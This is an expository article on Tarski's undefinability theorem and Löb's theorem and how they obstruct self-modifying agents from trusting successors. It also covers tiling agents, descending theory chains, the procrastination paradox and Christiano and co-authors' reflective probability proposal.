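# Tarski's undefinability of truth as an obstacle to self-reflective agents

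## What Tarski proved and why it matters to an agent that reasons about itself

Tarski's undefinability theorem, published by the Polish logician Alfred Tarski in 1933, limits how far a formal language can describe its own sentences. In its best-known form, the theorem is that no formula in the language of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. The same argument applies to any formal language that has negation and can describe its own grammar, including set theory and most other systems people would use to formalise serious reasoning. It also applies to a common theoretical model of an artificial agent, in which the agent stores its beliefs as formal sentences and reaches new ones by proof.

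Bolander (2005), in *Self-reference and Logic*, describes a small agent of this kind. It moves blocks around and holds beliefs such as on(black box, floor). To reason about its own beliefs it needs further sentences, such as agent('on(black box, floor)'), which means that the quoted sentence belongs to the agent's model of the world. That much is harmless. The risk begins when the agent generalises over all its beliefs, because the general statement is then one of the sentences it is about. The generalisation that matters here is "whatever I conclude is true", or more formally:

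for every sentence x, if I conclude x, then x is True.

An agent can use this statement if it can rewrite its own program or build a successor. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, for an agent that reasons by logic, trusting a successor means proving that the successor's conclusions will be true. The agent cannot check those conclusions one at a time, because the successor has not drawn them yet. Tarski's 1969 Scientific American article, *Truth and Proof*, gives a human example of the same problem. A historian finds that, on one reading of an ancient term, all the known theorems of some mathematician are true, and conjectures that the same will hold for works still undiscovered. If "it is true that all cats are black" were only a longer way of writing "all cats are black", the historian could not state the conjecture, because there is no list of sentences to assert in its place. "True"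 therefore has to work as a predicate that applies to sentences one has not seen.

### The theorem

The language of arithmetic has symbols for 0, 1, +, ×, = and <, variables that range over the natural numbers, connectives such as "not" and "and", and the quantifiers "for every number" (∀) and "for some number" (∃). It has no names for sentences, so the logician Kurt Gödel gave each sentence its own number, a method now called Gödel numbering. Many mechanical schemes can assign these numbers. For example, if "0" has the code 11 and "=" has the code 12, writing the codes in a row gives the sentence 0 = 0 the number 111211. If "not" has the code 13, the negation of that sentence has the number 13111211, which is 13,000,000 more. Negating a sentence therefore corresponds to an arithmetic operation on its number, and so does every other operation on the form of sentences. From here on, 'φ' stands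 for the number that encodes the sentence φ.

A truth predicate would be a formula True(x) that holds of 'φ' exactly when φ is true. Tarski's test for such a predicate is the T-schema, the demand that

True('φ') ↔ φ

hold for every sentence φ of the language. The stock example in English is that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, called a definition of truth adequate if every such equivalence follows from it. This asks for less than it may seem to. An adequate definition gives no method for finding out whether snow is white; it only fixes what calling the sentence true amounts to.

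A definition of truth can easily pass the test if the language has finitely many sentences. If there are a thousand, "x is true" can be defined as "x is the first sentence on the list and [the first sentence itself], or x is the second sentence and [the second sentence itself]", and so on to the end. This definition contains every sentence of the language as a proper part, so it cannot be one of them and must belong to a larger language. Tarski remarked on this in passing, and it anticipates the general result.

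For arithmetic, the theorem is this:

> No formula True(x) in the language of arithmetic makes True('φ') ↔ φ true for every sentence φ of that language.

"True" here means true of the ordinary natural numbers. There is also a version about proof, which Salehi (2020) formulates in *Tarski's Undefinability Theorem and Diagonal Lemma*. It states that a consistent theory does not contain all the instances of the T-schema, whichever formula one picks as True(x). *A Reunion of Godel, Tarski, Carnap, and Rosser* (2022) has a sharper form, in which the full set of instances contradicts even Robinson's arithmetic, a very weak system without mathematical induction. The sharper form is the relevant one for an agent because, if its designers add the T-schema to its axioms, the agent becomes inconsistent and by ordinary logic can then prove anything, including that any given successor is safe.

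### The proof

Some formulas have a free variable, a gap where a number can go. An example is "x is even", written in symbols as ∃y (x = y + y). Filling the gap with a number gives a sentence, and that number can be the formula's own code. If the code of "x is even" were 5170, applying the formula to its own code would give "5170 is even", which is true. The function diag(n) gives the code of the sentence that results from applying the formula with code n to the number n. Computing diag(n) is a mechanical substitution, and arithmetic can define the result of any mechanical calculation.

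Now suppose that a truth predicate True(x) exists.

1. Let D(x) be the formula ¬True(diag(x)). It means: the formula with code x, applied to its own code, is not True.
2. D(x) is itself a formula with one gap, so it has a code. Call it d.
3. Apply D to its own code. The result is the sentence D(d), which by step 1 amounts to ¬True(diag(d)).
4. But diag(d) is the code of the formula with code d applied to d, and that sentence is D(d). So diag(d) = 'D(d)', and therefore D(d) ↔ ¬True('D(d)').
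5. The T-schema, for this same sentence, demands True('D(d)') ↔ D(d).
6. Steps 4 and 5 together give True('D(d)') ↔ ¬True('D(d)'), a contradiction. So there is no such predicate.

(Strictly, the language has no symbol diag, and D(x) has to be "for every y, if y is the diagonal number of x, then not True(y)". The argument is unaffected.)

D(d) is the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", without the word "this". A sentence cannot contain a quotation of itself, because the quotation would have to be as long as the whole sentence. D(d) instead contains the code of a shorter expression and instructions for assembling the whole sentence from it. The informal precursor of D(x) is Grelling's paradox, which Bolander also discusses. A word is heterological if it is not true of itself. For example, "long" is heterological because it is a short word, while "short" is not heterological. Whether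 "heterological" is itself heterological is paradoxical, because either answer implies the other.

Steps 1 to 4 used no special property of True, so replacing ¬True(x) with any formula Ψ(x) gives a sentence θ with θ ↔ Ψ('θ'). That is, θ is equivalent to the claim that its own code has the property Ψ. This is the diagonal lemma, and even Robinson's arithmetic proves the equivalence. The construction is known for being easy to check but hard to understand. Salehi collects logicians' complaints about it, including Vann McGee's that it has "a rabbit-out-of-a-hat quality for everyone".

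The trouble is hard to blame on one odd sentence that a designer could forbid the agent to use. Salehi's paper shows that the diagonal lemma and Tarski's theorem, read as claims about the ordinary numbers, are equivalent. To derive the lemma from the theorem, suppose truth is undefinable, and take any formula Ψ. Then ¬Ψ does not define truth, so for some sentence θ, ¬Ψ('θ') and θ have different truth values. Ψ('θ') and θ therefore have the same truth value, which is what the lemma requires of θ.

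Salehi also gives a proof that doesn't use the liar sentence, building instead on Berry's paradox of "the least number not specifiable in fewer than 100 symbols". With a truth predicate, arithmetic could express "x is the least number that no formula shorter than k defines". Let ℓ be the length of that formula with k as a variable, and then set k to 6ℓ. By Salehi's count, the completed formula has length 24 + 5ℓ, which is less than 6ℓ. So a formula shorter than 6ℓ defines a number that no formula shorter than 6ℓ defines. Salehi concedes that it is debatable whether this proof is free of circularity, but it reaches a contradiction without using a sentence about its own truth.

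### How the result came about

Tarski lectured on the concept of truth in 1930, and a colleague presented his monograph to the Warsaw Scientific Society in March 1931, when it contained only conjectures about undefinability. Tarski added the theorem, using Gödel's diagonal technique, when the manuscript was already at the printer, and the Polish book appeared in 1933. Most readers read it in a German translation dated 1935, although the journal volume seems to have come out only in 1936, so the literature gives both years. Gödel had found the undefinability of arithmetical truth in 1930, while working toward the incompleteness theorems. He described it in a 1931 letter to John von Neumann but never published it.

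Tarski's 1933 theorem was about a very expressive language of classes, not arithmetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Tarski* (2006), he had a working method for defining truth, found that it failed for this language, and asked whether the method was at fault or the goal was impossible. The theorem showed that the goal was impossible with the mathematical means he then allowed. In the postscript to the German version, he admitted stronger means, with which truth for that language can be defined.

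### What remains definable

By the theorem, no single formula of the language satisfies the T-schema for every sentence of that language. Adding a new symbol "True" does not help if the schema must also cover sentences that contain the symbol, because D(x) can then use it too. The contradiction disappears if the schema covers only sentences without the new symbol. Tarski traced the liar paradox to two assumptions, that the language can express the truth of its own sentences and that ordinary logic holds. He declined to consider giving up the logic.

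Truth for sentences of limited complexity is definable in arithmetic itself. Sentences with no quantifiers, such as 2 + 3 = 5, can each be settled by calculation, so some formula True₀(x) defines truth for them all. This definition can be extended to sentences with one quantifier in front: ∃y (y × y = 49) is true if and only if there is a number n such that True₀ holds of 'n × n = 49', and that condition is again a formula of arithmetic. Repeating the step gives True₁, True₂ and so on, where True₂ covers sentences of the form "for some x, for every y, …" and each later predicate allows one more switch between the two quantifiers. Each predicate needs about as many switches as the sentences it covers, so no single formula can serve for all levels. The diagonal sentence for True₅, for example, produces no contradiction. It has the form "not True₅(…)", which True₅ does not cover, so True₅ does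 not hold of it and the sentence is true. An agent could therefore state "every conclusion of mine with at most five switches is true". That would cover a good deal of ordinary mathematics. The conjecture that there are infinitely many twin primes needs only one switch, because it has the form "for every n there is a larger p such that p and p + 2 are prime".

Provability is also definable, for sentences of any complexity. Checking a proof means confirming that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, which is a calculation. So arithmetic has a formula for "x is the code of a proof of the sentence with code y", and Prov(y) is the claim that such an x exists. For example, Peano arithmetic, the usual axiom system for the natural numbers, proves 1 + 1 = 2 in a few lines. Those lines have a code, so Prov('1 + 1 = 2') is true. Tarski concluded that the set of provable sentences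 must differ from the set of true sentences, since the latter is not definable in arithmetic. Everything provable is true, because the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth. Hence some true sentences have no proof, which is a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

So an agent that concludes only what it can prove can define "I conclude x" but not "x is true", and it needs both to state that all its conclusions are true. The closest it can come is the soundness schema, which consists of a sentence "if φ is provable, then φ" for each sentence φ. These sentences need no truth predicate, but Löb's theorem severely restricts which of them a consistent theory can prove.

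Finally, truth for the whole of arithmetic can be defined in a richer language. Tarski called the language under discussion the object language and the language of the definition the metalanguage. He held that the metalanguage must be "essentially richer", which in the simplest cases means that it has variables for a higher type of object. Adding variables for sets of numbers to arithmetic gives such a language. In it, a sentence φ of arithmetic is defined as true if its code belongs to a set S with these properties: S contains the code of a quantifier-free sentence exactly when calculation confirms the sentence, the code of "not ψ" exactly when it lacks the code of ψ, the code of "ψ and χ" exactly when it contains the codes of both, and the code of "for every x, ψ(x)" exactly when it contains the codes of ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on. For example, S contains the code of ∀x (x + 0 = x) because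 it contains the codes of 0 + 0 = 0, 1 + 0 = 1 and so on. S is infinite and can't be described in arithmetic, whose variables stand for single numbers. Truth for the new language can't be defined in that language either, so the construction leads to a hierarchy of languages.

The theorem also does not apply to notions weaker than truth. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, presented a probability function as a "loophole" of this kind.

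### Standard and nonstandard models

A model of a set of axioms is a collection of objects, with a meaning for each symbol, in which all the axioms are true. The standard model of arithmetic consists of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. To see that there are others, suppose we add to the axioms a new name c and the infinitely many statements c > 0, c > 1, c > 2, …. Any finite number of these statements are true of the ordinary numbers if c is large enough. By the compactness theorem of first-order logic, a set of sentences has a model if every finite part of it has one. So there is a model of the same axioms in which c exceeds every ordinary number. It also contains c + 1, c − 1 and 2 × c. Models with such "infinite" numbers are called nonstandard, and no further axioms in the same language can exclude them, since the same argument applies to the longer list.

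If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can prove for each ordinary number that the number is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove the general statement that no number is such a code. The general statement is therefore false in some model of Peano arithmetic. In that model, the code of the supposed proof is an infinite number, which corresponds to no proof that anybody could write down, and Prov('0 = 1') is true even though 0 = 1 is false. An agent that reasons from the axioms alone cannot rule out this model, which is one way to see why it cannot simply take "if φ is provable, then φ" for granted.

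Tarski's theorem also applies to nonstandard models. Robinson's arithmetic proves D(d) ↔ ¬True('D(d)') for any formula in the role of True, so the equivalence holds in every model of those axioms, and the T-schema fails in every one. Nonstandard models can still be useful to a theory of probability because they can contain infinitely small quantities. If the language can express fractions, a model with an infinite number c also contains 1/c, which is greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. Two quantities in such a model can therefore differ by an amount that no ordinary measurement would detect.

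## Keeping truth one level up: hierarchies and successors that must be weaker

Tarski's answer to the theorem was to define truth for each language in the next one up. The hierarchy starts with the language of arithmetic, L₀. Adding a predicate "true in L₀", with axioms for how it treats "not", "and" and the quantifiers, gives a larger language, L₁. Adding "true in L₁" gives L₂, and so on.

The axioms of L₁ are consistent, because they are all true when "true in L₀" refers to the actual set of true arithmetical sentences. L₁ also provides the kind of general statement the agent wanted. With mathematical induction for the new predicate, a reasoner in L₁ can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true in L₀, and therefore that Peano arithmetic never proves 0 = 1, which Peano arithmetic itself cannot prove. Logicians still work this way. Textbooks define "true in a model" in set theory,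 for models that are sets, and do not attempt to define truth for the whole universe of sets.

A mathematician can always add another level, but an agent that builds successors moves down the levels. A parent that reasons in L₁ can prove that a successor confined to L₀ will conclude only truths. That successor has no truth predicate, so it cannot state the same claim about its own successor. If the successor also reasons in L₁, the parent needs a truth predicate for L₁ inside L₁ to state that everything its successor proves is true, and by Tarski's theorem no such predicate exists.

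### Löb's theorem

Perhaps the parent does not need the general statement. If it has a single goal G, it could make do with sentences such as "if my successor can prove that pressing this switch achieves G, then pressing this switch achieves G". These mention provability and not truth. They are instances of the soundness schema, and Tarski's theorem does not stand in their way. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 does. For any theory T that includes Peano arithmetic:

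> If T proves "if φ is provable in T, then φ", then T proves φ.

So T proves the instance of its own soundness schema for a sentence φ only if it also proves φ. If φ is 0 = 1, the instance amounts to "T is consistent", and the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If T proves its own consistency, it also proves 0 = 1.

The proof starts by using the diagonal lemma to construct a relative of the liar, a sentence L equivalent to "if L is provable in T, then φ".

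1. Suppose T proves L. Then T proves "if L is provable, then φ".
2. T can also check the proof of L, so it proves "L is provable". Hence T proves φ.
3. Steps 1 and 2 are elementary enough for T to formalise. So T proves "if L is provable, then φ is provable".
4. By assumption, T proves "if φ is provable, then φ". Joined to step 3, this gives "if L is provable, then φ".
5. But that sentence is equivalent to L. So T proves L, and by steps 1 and 2 it proves φ.

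Tarski's theorem and Löb's theorem both use the diagonal lemma, but Tarski's limits what a language can express, and Löb's limits what a theory can prove. No formula of arithmetic means "true". Arithmetic can express the soundness schema for Peano arithmetic, and every instance of it is true, but Löb's theorem limits which instances Peano arithmetic can prove. Adding a truth predicate from one level up removes the first limit but not the second. An agent that receives one can prove that its old theory is sound, but not that the theory it now uses, which includes the axioms about truth, is sound.

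The proof of Löb's theorem relies on only three properties of provability: if T proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable; T proves that whatever is provable is provably provable; and T proves that provability carries over from premises to conclusion. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief meet the same conditions. Logics of knowledge also contain the axiom "if I know φ, then φ", which is a soundness schema for knowledge, and they become inconsistent once the language has self-referential sentences like L. The usual logic of belief becomes inconsistent too, because it assumes that the agent believes no contradictions. Replacing "prove" with "know" or "believe" therefore does not avoid the problem, and most formal models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy build on one of these logics.

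### Why a parent cannot vouch for its equal

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to self-modifying agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A design "tiles" if an agent with that design will approve a successor with the same design, and so on, the way a tile repeats across a floor. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* gives the argument one would like such an agent to use: my successor reasons much as I do, my reasoning is sound, so its reasoning is sound too.

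In simplified form, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents follow one rule: take an action only after proving, in theory T, that the action achieves the goal G. Building a successor is itself an action, so the parent needs a proof that building it achieves G. Suppose the successor follows the same rule with the same T. The parent reasons:

1. The successor acts only on proofs. For every action b, if the successor takes b, then T proves "if the successor takes b, then G".
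2. What T proves is true. So for every action b, if the successor takes b, then G.
3. The successor will take some action. So building it achieves G.

The parent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's program. Step 2 runs into the Löbian obstacle because it requires T to prove its own soundness schema, at least for sentences about the successor's actions. By Löb's theorem, T can do so only if it already proves that each action open to the successor would lead to G. In that case the successor could act at random, and its search for proofs would be pointless.

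The parent could skip step 2 and check the actions one by one only if it could work out in advance what the successor will do, and then the successor would hardly be the more intelligent of the two. In *Vingean Reflection: Reliable Reasoning for Self-Improving Agents* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares compare the parent to the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue. The programmers could not predict its moves, or they would have played world-class chess themselves, but they knew from its code that it was trying to win. Fallenstein and Soares call this kind of abstract reasoning Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict minds smarter than one's own. Step 1 doesn't require the parent to predict any particular action because it covers all actions at once.

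An earlier paper by the same pair, *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014), uses utilities instead of a single goal. It describes an agent with a safe fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that nobody fully trusts. This component may propose another action if it supplies a proof in T that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. A human designer can justify this arrangement by arguing that the agent either takes the fallback or does something provably at least as good, and that what T proves is true. The agent cannot justify a successor of the same design this way, because it cannot prove that what T proves is true.

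Fallenstein and Soares found a further difficulty for the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewites itself once it has proved that rewriting is better than continuing unchanged. The machine cannot rule out that its own theory is inconsistent, in which case the unchanged machine might later find a "proof" for any policy, including the best one. It therefore cannot prove that a given rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* argues again for the general idea of making self-modifications carry proofs, in light of progress in program verification and large language models.

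### Theories that count down

Löb's theorem allows a theory to prove the soundness of a weaker one. Let T+1 be T plus the soundness schema for T, let T+2 be T+1 plus the soundness schema for T+1, and so on. If everything T proves is true, then everything T+1 proves is also true, and the same argument applies at each later stage, so adding these schemas never introduces a false theorem. A parent that uses T+1 can take step 2 for a successor that uses T.

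Each generation uses up one level. An agent with T+3 can build a successor with T+2, which can build one with T+1, which can build one with T. The last agent has no soundness schema, so it can't use this argument to approve a successor, and the first agent can have at most three generations of successors. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that can rewrite itself seven times, and say that this "does not seem particularly satisfactory".

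Starting from an infinite level only postpones the end, because the ordinals, the numbers used to index these levels, have no endless descending sequence. T+ω contains the axioms of T+n for every finite n, so it proves each T+n sound. But it cannot prove its own soundness, or even the general claim that all the T+n are consistent. A contradiction in T+ω would use finitely many axioms and so would already appear in some T+n, so proving the general claim would also prove T+ω consistent. An agent with T+ω therefore has to pick a particular finite n for its successor. It can pick a billion, but each later successor must then use a smaller number. An agent with T+(ω+1) gains one extra generation before it has to choose.

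Each successor can also prove less mathematics than its parent. In the hydra game, a player chops heads off a branching creature that grows new ones after each cut, and the player always wins eventually, however badly they play. Peano arithmetic can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but proving it for all heights takes something like T+1. A successor restricted to T could not prove this general fact, which its parent knew.

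### Descending without end

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for an endless chain of theories T−0, T−1, T−2, …, in which each proves the next sound and all contain at least T. (The minus sign only marks position in the chain.) Simply giving every theory the soundness schema for the next one fails. Let C be the statement that from some point on, all the theories in the chain are consistent. Every theory in the chain proves C. If C holds, some theory in the chain is consistent, and because that theory contains T and proves C, T together with C is consistent. T together with C therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. T−0 contains T and proves C, so it is inconsistent too.

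The repair is to attach a condition. Let ψ(n) say that n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. T−n consists of T and, for each formula φ, the axiom

if ψ(n), then for every x, if φ(x) is provable in T−(n+1), then φ(x).

For any particular n, whether ψ(n) holds can be calculated. If ZFC is consistent, T can therefore prove ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on, and each theory in the chain proves the next one sound. But T cannot prove that ψ(n) holds for all n, since that would prove ZFC consistent. The argument about C no longer works, because it requires a claim about the whole chain.

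The proof that T−0 is consistent, with Peano arithmetic as T, uses Tarski's hierarchy by working in a theory with a truth predicate that covers only sentences of arithmetic. Suppose T−0 proved 0 = 1. The proof would contain a first false line. The rules preserve truth and the axioms of T are true, so that line must be one of the conditional axioms. For such an axiom to be false, ψ(0) must hold and T−1 must prove some falsehood. That proof has a first false line too, so ψ(1) holds and T−2 proves a falsehood, and so on down the chain. Hence ψ(n) holds for every n and ZFC is consistent. If T−0 were inconsistent, ZFC could prove that it was and, by this argument, prove its own consistency, which is possible only if ZFC is inconsistent. Truth one level up is therefore useful to the people who check the design, though the agents in the chain never use it.

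These theories are consistent, but they have a serious defect. Fallenstein (2013) points out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that they are unsound, meaning that they prove false statements. T−0 proves that some number is the code of a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, no ordinary number fits, so T−0 has only nonstandard models, in which the supposed code is an infinite number. The agent would not be right to trust its successors' proofs in any model that describes the actual natural numbers.

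### The button that is never pressed

Every endless chain of this kind is unsound. To see why, suppose an agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. At each step, it can press the button or leave that to its successor at the next step. It reasons, "If I wait, my successor will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. Either way it gets pressed, so I can wait." Every successor reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

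This becomes a theorem for any list of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, … that a computer could write out, in which each theory proves the soundness schema for the next. At step n, an agent using Tₙ searches, up to some generous limit, for a proof that the button will get pressed after step n. It waits if it finds one and presses otherwise. Tₙ can prove that the agent at step n + 1 either presses, or waits because it has a proof in Tₙ₊₁ of a later press. Tₙ also proves Tₙ₊₁ sound, so it proves that some agent presses after step n in both cases. Every agent finds this proof and waits, so the button is never pressed and each theory has proved a falsehood. This establishes the procrastination theorem, which states that the theories in such a list cannot all be sound. For the chain T−0, T−1, …, the press happens at an infinite step in the nonstandard models.

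Fallenstein and Soares point out that the Löbian obstacle can protect an agent from the paradox. An agent that uses plain ZFC cannot justify trusting its later self, so it cannot justify waiting and presses the button. They warn that a remedy for the obstacle must not reintroduce the paradox. The paradox depends little on formal proof and requires only enough trust in the successor's reasoning, and a version of it also affects agents that reason with probabilities.

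### Partial solutions

Fallenstein's 2013 note, which reports joint work with Paul Christiano, keeps the chain of theories but weakens their axioms. The nth theory's axiom is only that if ψ(n), then the next theory is consistent. These theories are sound if ZFC is consistent. Consistency is also enough for an important class of goals, those of the form "for every time t, such-and-such holds", where a calculation can settle each case. If such a statement is false, even a weak theory can verify a counterexample, so a consistent successor cannot prove the statement. Fallenstein's example of such a goal is "do not destroy the world", assuming a computer could in principle simulate the world. "The button gets pressed at some time" does not have this form, so the agent has no proof that waiting is fine.

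Fallenstein and Soares also express comparisons of expected utility as statements in this class, provided that the utilities are computable and later ones count for less and less. "Plan A is at least as good as the fallback" becomes the statement that, for every pair of cut-off times, plan A's utility up to one cut-off, with the maximum possible afterwards, is at least the fallback's utility up to the other cut-off, with nothing afterwards. The successors in this chain still get weaker, since each theory proves the next one consistent and the next one cannot prove that about itself. But their proof-theoretic ordinals, the usual measure of a theory's strength, stop falling after finitely many steps, again because ordinals cannot descend forever.

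Fallenstein's other proposal lets parent and successor use exactly the same theory. It adds a symbol κ for a number whose value the agent does not know, and an axiom that if κ > 0 and the theory proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ. Goals take the form "G holds for the next κ steps". The axiom is harmless when κ is 0, because its condition is false, and induction shows that κ may also be 1, 2 or any other natural number. Viewed from outside the theory, there is therefore no fixed limit on how many times trust can be passed on. The agent still cannot put off pressing the button, because κ could be 0 for all it knows. It is also unclear what κ would stand for in an agent's picture of the world.

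In their 2015 report, Fallenstein and Soares ask for a precise statement of the problem and a firm understanding of why a system solves it, in models where the parent reasons about a smarter successor without predicting its actions. They use formal proofs because these are the best available model of abstract reasoning, though they do not think real agents will decide everything by proof. In their 2014 paper, they consider the chain of consistent theories more promising than a finite countdown, and call a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

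By mid-2015 some proposals passed both tests, and *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* (Demski, 2015) collected harder tests from a MIRI workshop. In one, an agent proves a difficult theorem, writes it in a notebook, and reads the entry a week later. It knows that it must have had a proof, but it cannot conclude that the theorem is true. Nik Weaver proposes letting the agent act on "it is provable that φ" as it would on φ, without believing φ. This solves the notebook problem but does not remove the original obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) also suggests letting the second agent think but not act, which for a self-modifying program could mean that it cannot modify some of its code. This is a significant restriction, but designers might want it anyway.

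Another test is whether an agent with a strict safety rule can keep itself running. If it cannot prove that its future self will be safe, the rule may favour shutting down permanently. Agents in the descending chains avoid this by rewriting themselves to use the next theory every time they examine their own code. Agents with κ don't need to rewrite themselves, but Yudkowsky objected that they trust their future selves only because time has passed, which amounts to much the same modification.

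In a third test, an agent watches an exact copy of itself make a hard decision. Doing what the copy did would save effort, but neither the κ agents nor those in the chains can justify this for an exact copy. A commenter on Demski's post doubted that they should be able to. If "a copy of me chose this, so it must be safe" were reason enough, someone could make the agent take an arbitrary action by telling it that it was about to do so. Demski accepted the point and added the condition that the copy, or at least the agent at the end of a chain of imitators, must have reached the decision by its own reasoning.

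## Replacing truth with probability: the proposal of Christiano and co-authors

The agents described so far reason only by proof. *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, a 2013 draft paper by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, lets an agent assign probabilities to sentences instead. Its main idea is that a language which cannot contain its own truth predicate may still be able to contain its own probability function. The four were looking for a way round the Löbian obstacle. According to Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Christiano brought the idea to a workshop, where they spent a week proving that version after version would fail. A version that looked workable turned up a day after the workshop was due to end.

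### Why not leave some sentences undefined

The paper first considers two older responses to Tarski's theorem. One is the hierarchy of languages, and the other is to accept that sentences such as the liar are neither true nor false. The philosopher Saul Kripke worked out the second approach in 1975. He gives a single language a predicate True and fills in its meaning in stages. Sentences without the predicate, such as 0 = 0, get their usual values first. Then True('0 = 0') becomes true, then True('True('0 = 0')'), and so on. An "or" sentence becomes true as soon as one half is true, and a "for every" sentence becomes true once all its instances are. Eventually a stage adds nothing new. At that point φ and True('φ') always have the same status, so the language contains its own truth predicate. The liar sentence never gets a value, because it could get one only if it already had one.

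In an excerpt that MIRI published, Christiano and co-authors call this "somewhat unsatisfying". The language cannot have a predicate for "undefined", because "this sentence is false or undefined" would revive the paradox. There is also no limit on how many sentences stay undefined, and many of them matter to a self-reflective agent. One example is the generalisation "for every sentence x, if I conclude x, then x is True". If the agent concludes it, the instance about the generalisation itself cannot become true before the generalisation does. But the generalisation cannot become true before all its instances do, so it never becomes true. The philosopher Hartry Field, quoted in the essay *Infinitesimally False*, also complains that Kripke's logic lacks a reasonable "if … then". In that logic, even "if the liar sentence is true, then it is true" has no truth value.

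Campbell-Moore's *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* shows that Kripke's construction in stages also works for probabilities, but for some sentences it lets us assert only that the probability is somewhere between 0 and 1. Christiano and co-authors wanted a definite number for every sentence.

### Coherent probabilities

Let L be a language whose sentences can refer to sentences of L, and let T be a theory in L, such as ZFC. Let P be a function that assigns a number to every sentence of L. P is coherent if there is a probability distribution over models such that P(φ) is the total probability of the models in which φ is true. ZFC can neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. Suppose, for example, that a distribution assigns 60% probability to one model of ZFC in which the hypothesis is true and 40% to another in which it is false.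 Then P assigns 0.6 to the hypothesis, 0.4 to its negation, and 1 to every theorem of ZFC, however hard the theorem is to prove.

The paper also characterises coherence without mentioning models. P must give tautologies 1 and contradictions 0, and it must satisfy P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ). Readers of *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* found that they could not derive even P(φ and ψ) = P(ψ and φ) from these conditions. Also requiring equal probabilities for logically equivalent sentences makes the conditions sufficient for coherence.

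One can recover a distribution over models from such a P by going through all sentences in order and adding each one or its negation to a list at random, with the probability that P assigns given the choices so far. The finished list is a consistent theory that settles every sentence, so it has a model, and it contains φ with probability P(φ).

The next step is to add a symbol p to the language, giving a larger language L′. We describe the function P from outside the language, while p is a symbol within it, and p('φ') is meant to stand for the number P(φ). Coherence alone does not guarantee that p('φ') equals P(φ). A coherent P can give φ probability 0.9 and also give probability 1 to the sentence p('φ') < 0.1, in which case the reasoner is confident of φ but certain that it considers φ unlikely.

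### Strong reflection fails

The obvious remedy is to require that P be exactly right about itself. Strong reflection is the demand that, for every sentence φ of L′ and all rational numbers a and b,

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < p('φ') < b) = 1.

No coherent P satisfies this. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence G with G ↔ p('G') < 1. G is a probabilistic version of the liar sentence, equivalent to the claim that G's own probability is less than 1.

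1. Suppose P(G) < 1. By strong reflection, P gives probability 1 to p('G') < 1. That sentence is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1, which contradicts the assumption.
2. So P(G) = 1. Then P gives probability 1 to p('G') < 1, because this is what G amounts to. By strong reflection in the other direction, P(G) < 1, another contradiction.

Step 1 uses the left-to-right direction of the principle, and step 2 uses the right-to-left direction, without which the argument stops at P(G) = 1.

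### Weak reflection

Weak reflection keeps only the left-to-right half:

> If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < p('φ') < b) = 1.

So if P(φ) is 0.7, P gives probability 1 to the statement that p('φ') lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and to the same statement with any other margin around 0.7, however small. But P need not give probability 1 to the statement that p('φ') is exactly 0.7.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post worried that a one-way principle might be trivial, because P could simply give probability 1 to every sentence of the form a < p('φ') < b. Coherence rules this out, since p('φ') cannot be both below 0.4 and above 0.6. A limited converse follows for the same reason:

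> If P(a ≤ p('φ') ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

To see why, suppose P(φ) were greater than b. By weak reflection, P would give probability 1 to p('φ') > b, and so probability 0 to p('φ') lying in the interval from a to b. The case P(φ) < a is similar. P therefore gives probability 0 to any claim that places p('φ') at least some fixed positive distance from P(φ).

Consider a sentence H with H ↔ p('H') < 0.3, or "my probability is less than 30%". If P(H) were below 0.3, P would give probability 1 to p('H') < 0.3, which is equivalent to H, so P(H) would be 1. If P(H) were above 0.3, P would give probability 1 to p('H') > 0.3, so P(H) would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(H) must be 0.3. P therefore gives 30% probability to p('H') < 0.3 and 70% to p('H') ≥ 0.3, but probability 1 to p('H') being within any positive real distance of 0.3. As Yudkowsky puts it, a reasoner with these beliefs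 would answer a definite yes if asked whether the probability was over 0.2999, or under 0.30001.

Another commenter asked whether intervals that include their endpoints would allow a two-way principle, and Yudkowsky replied that the group had tried them without success. Even the left-to-right half fails for such intervals, as H shows. Because 0.3 lies in the interval from 0.3 to 0.4, endpoints included, P would have to give probability 1 to p('H') ≥ 0.3, which would make P(H) 0. Christiano was content to lose exact statements, remarking that programmers do not rely on exact comparisons of decimal numbers either.

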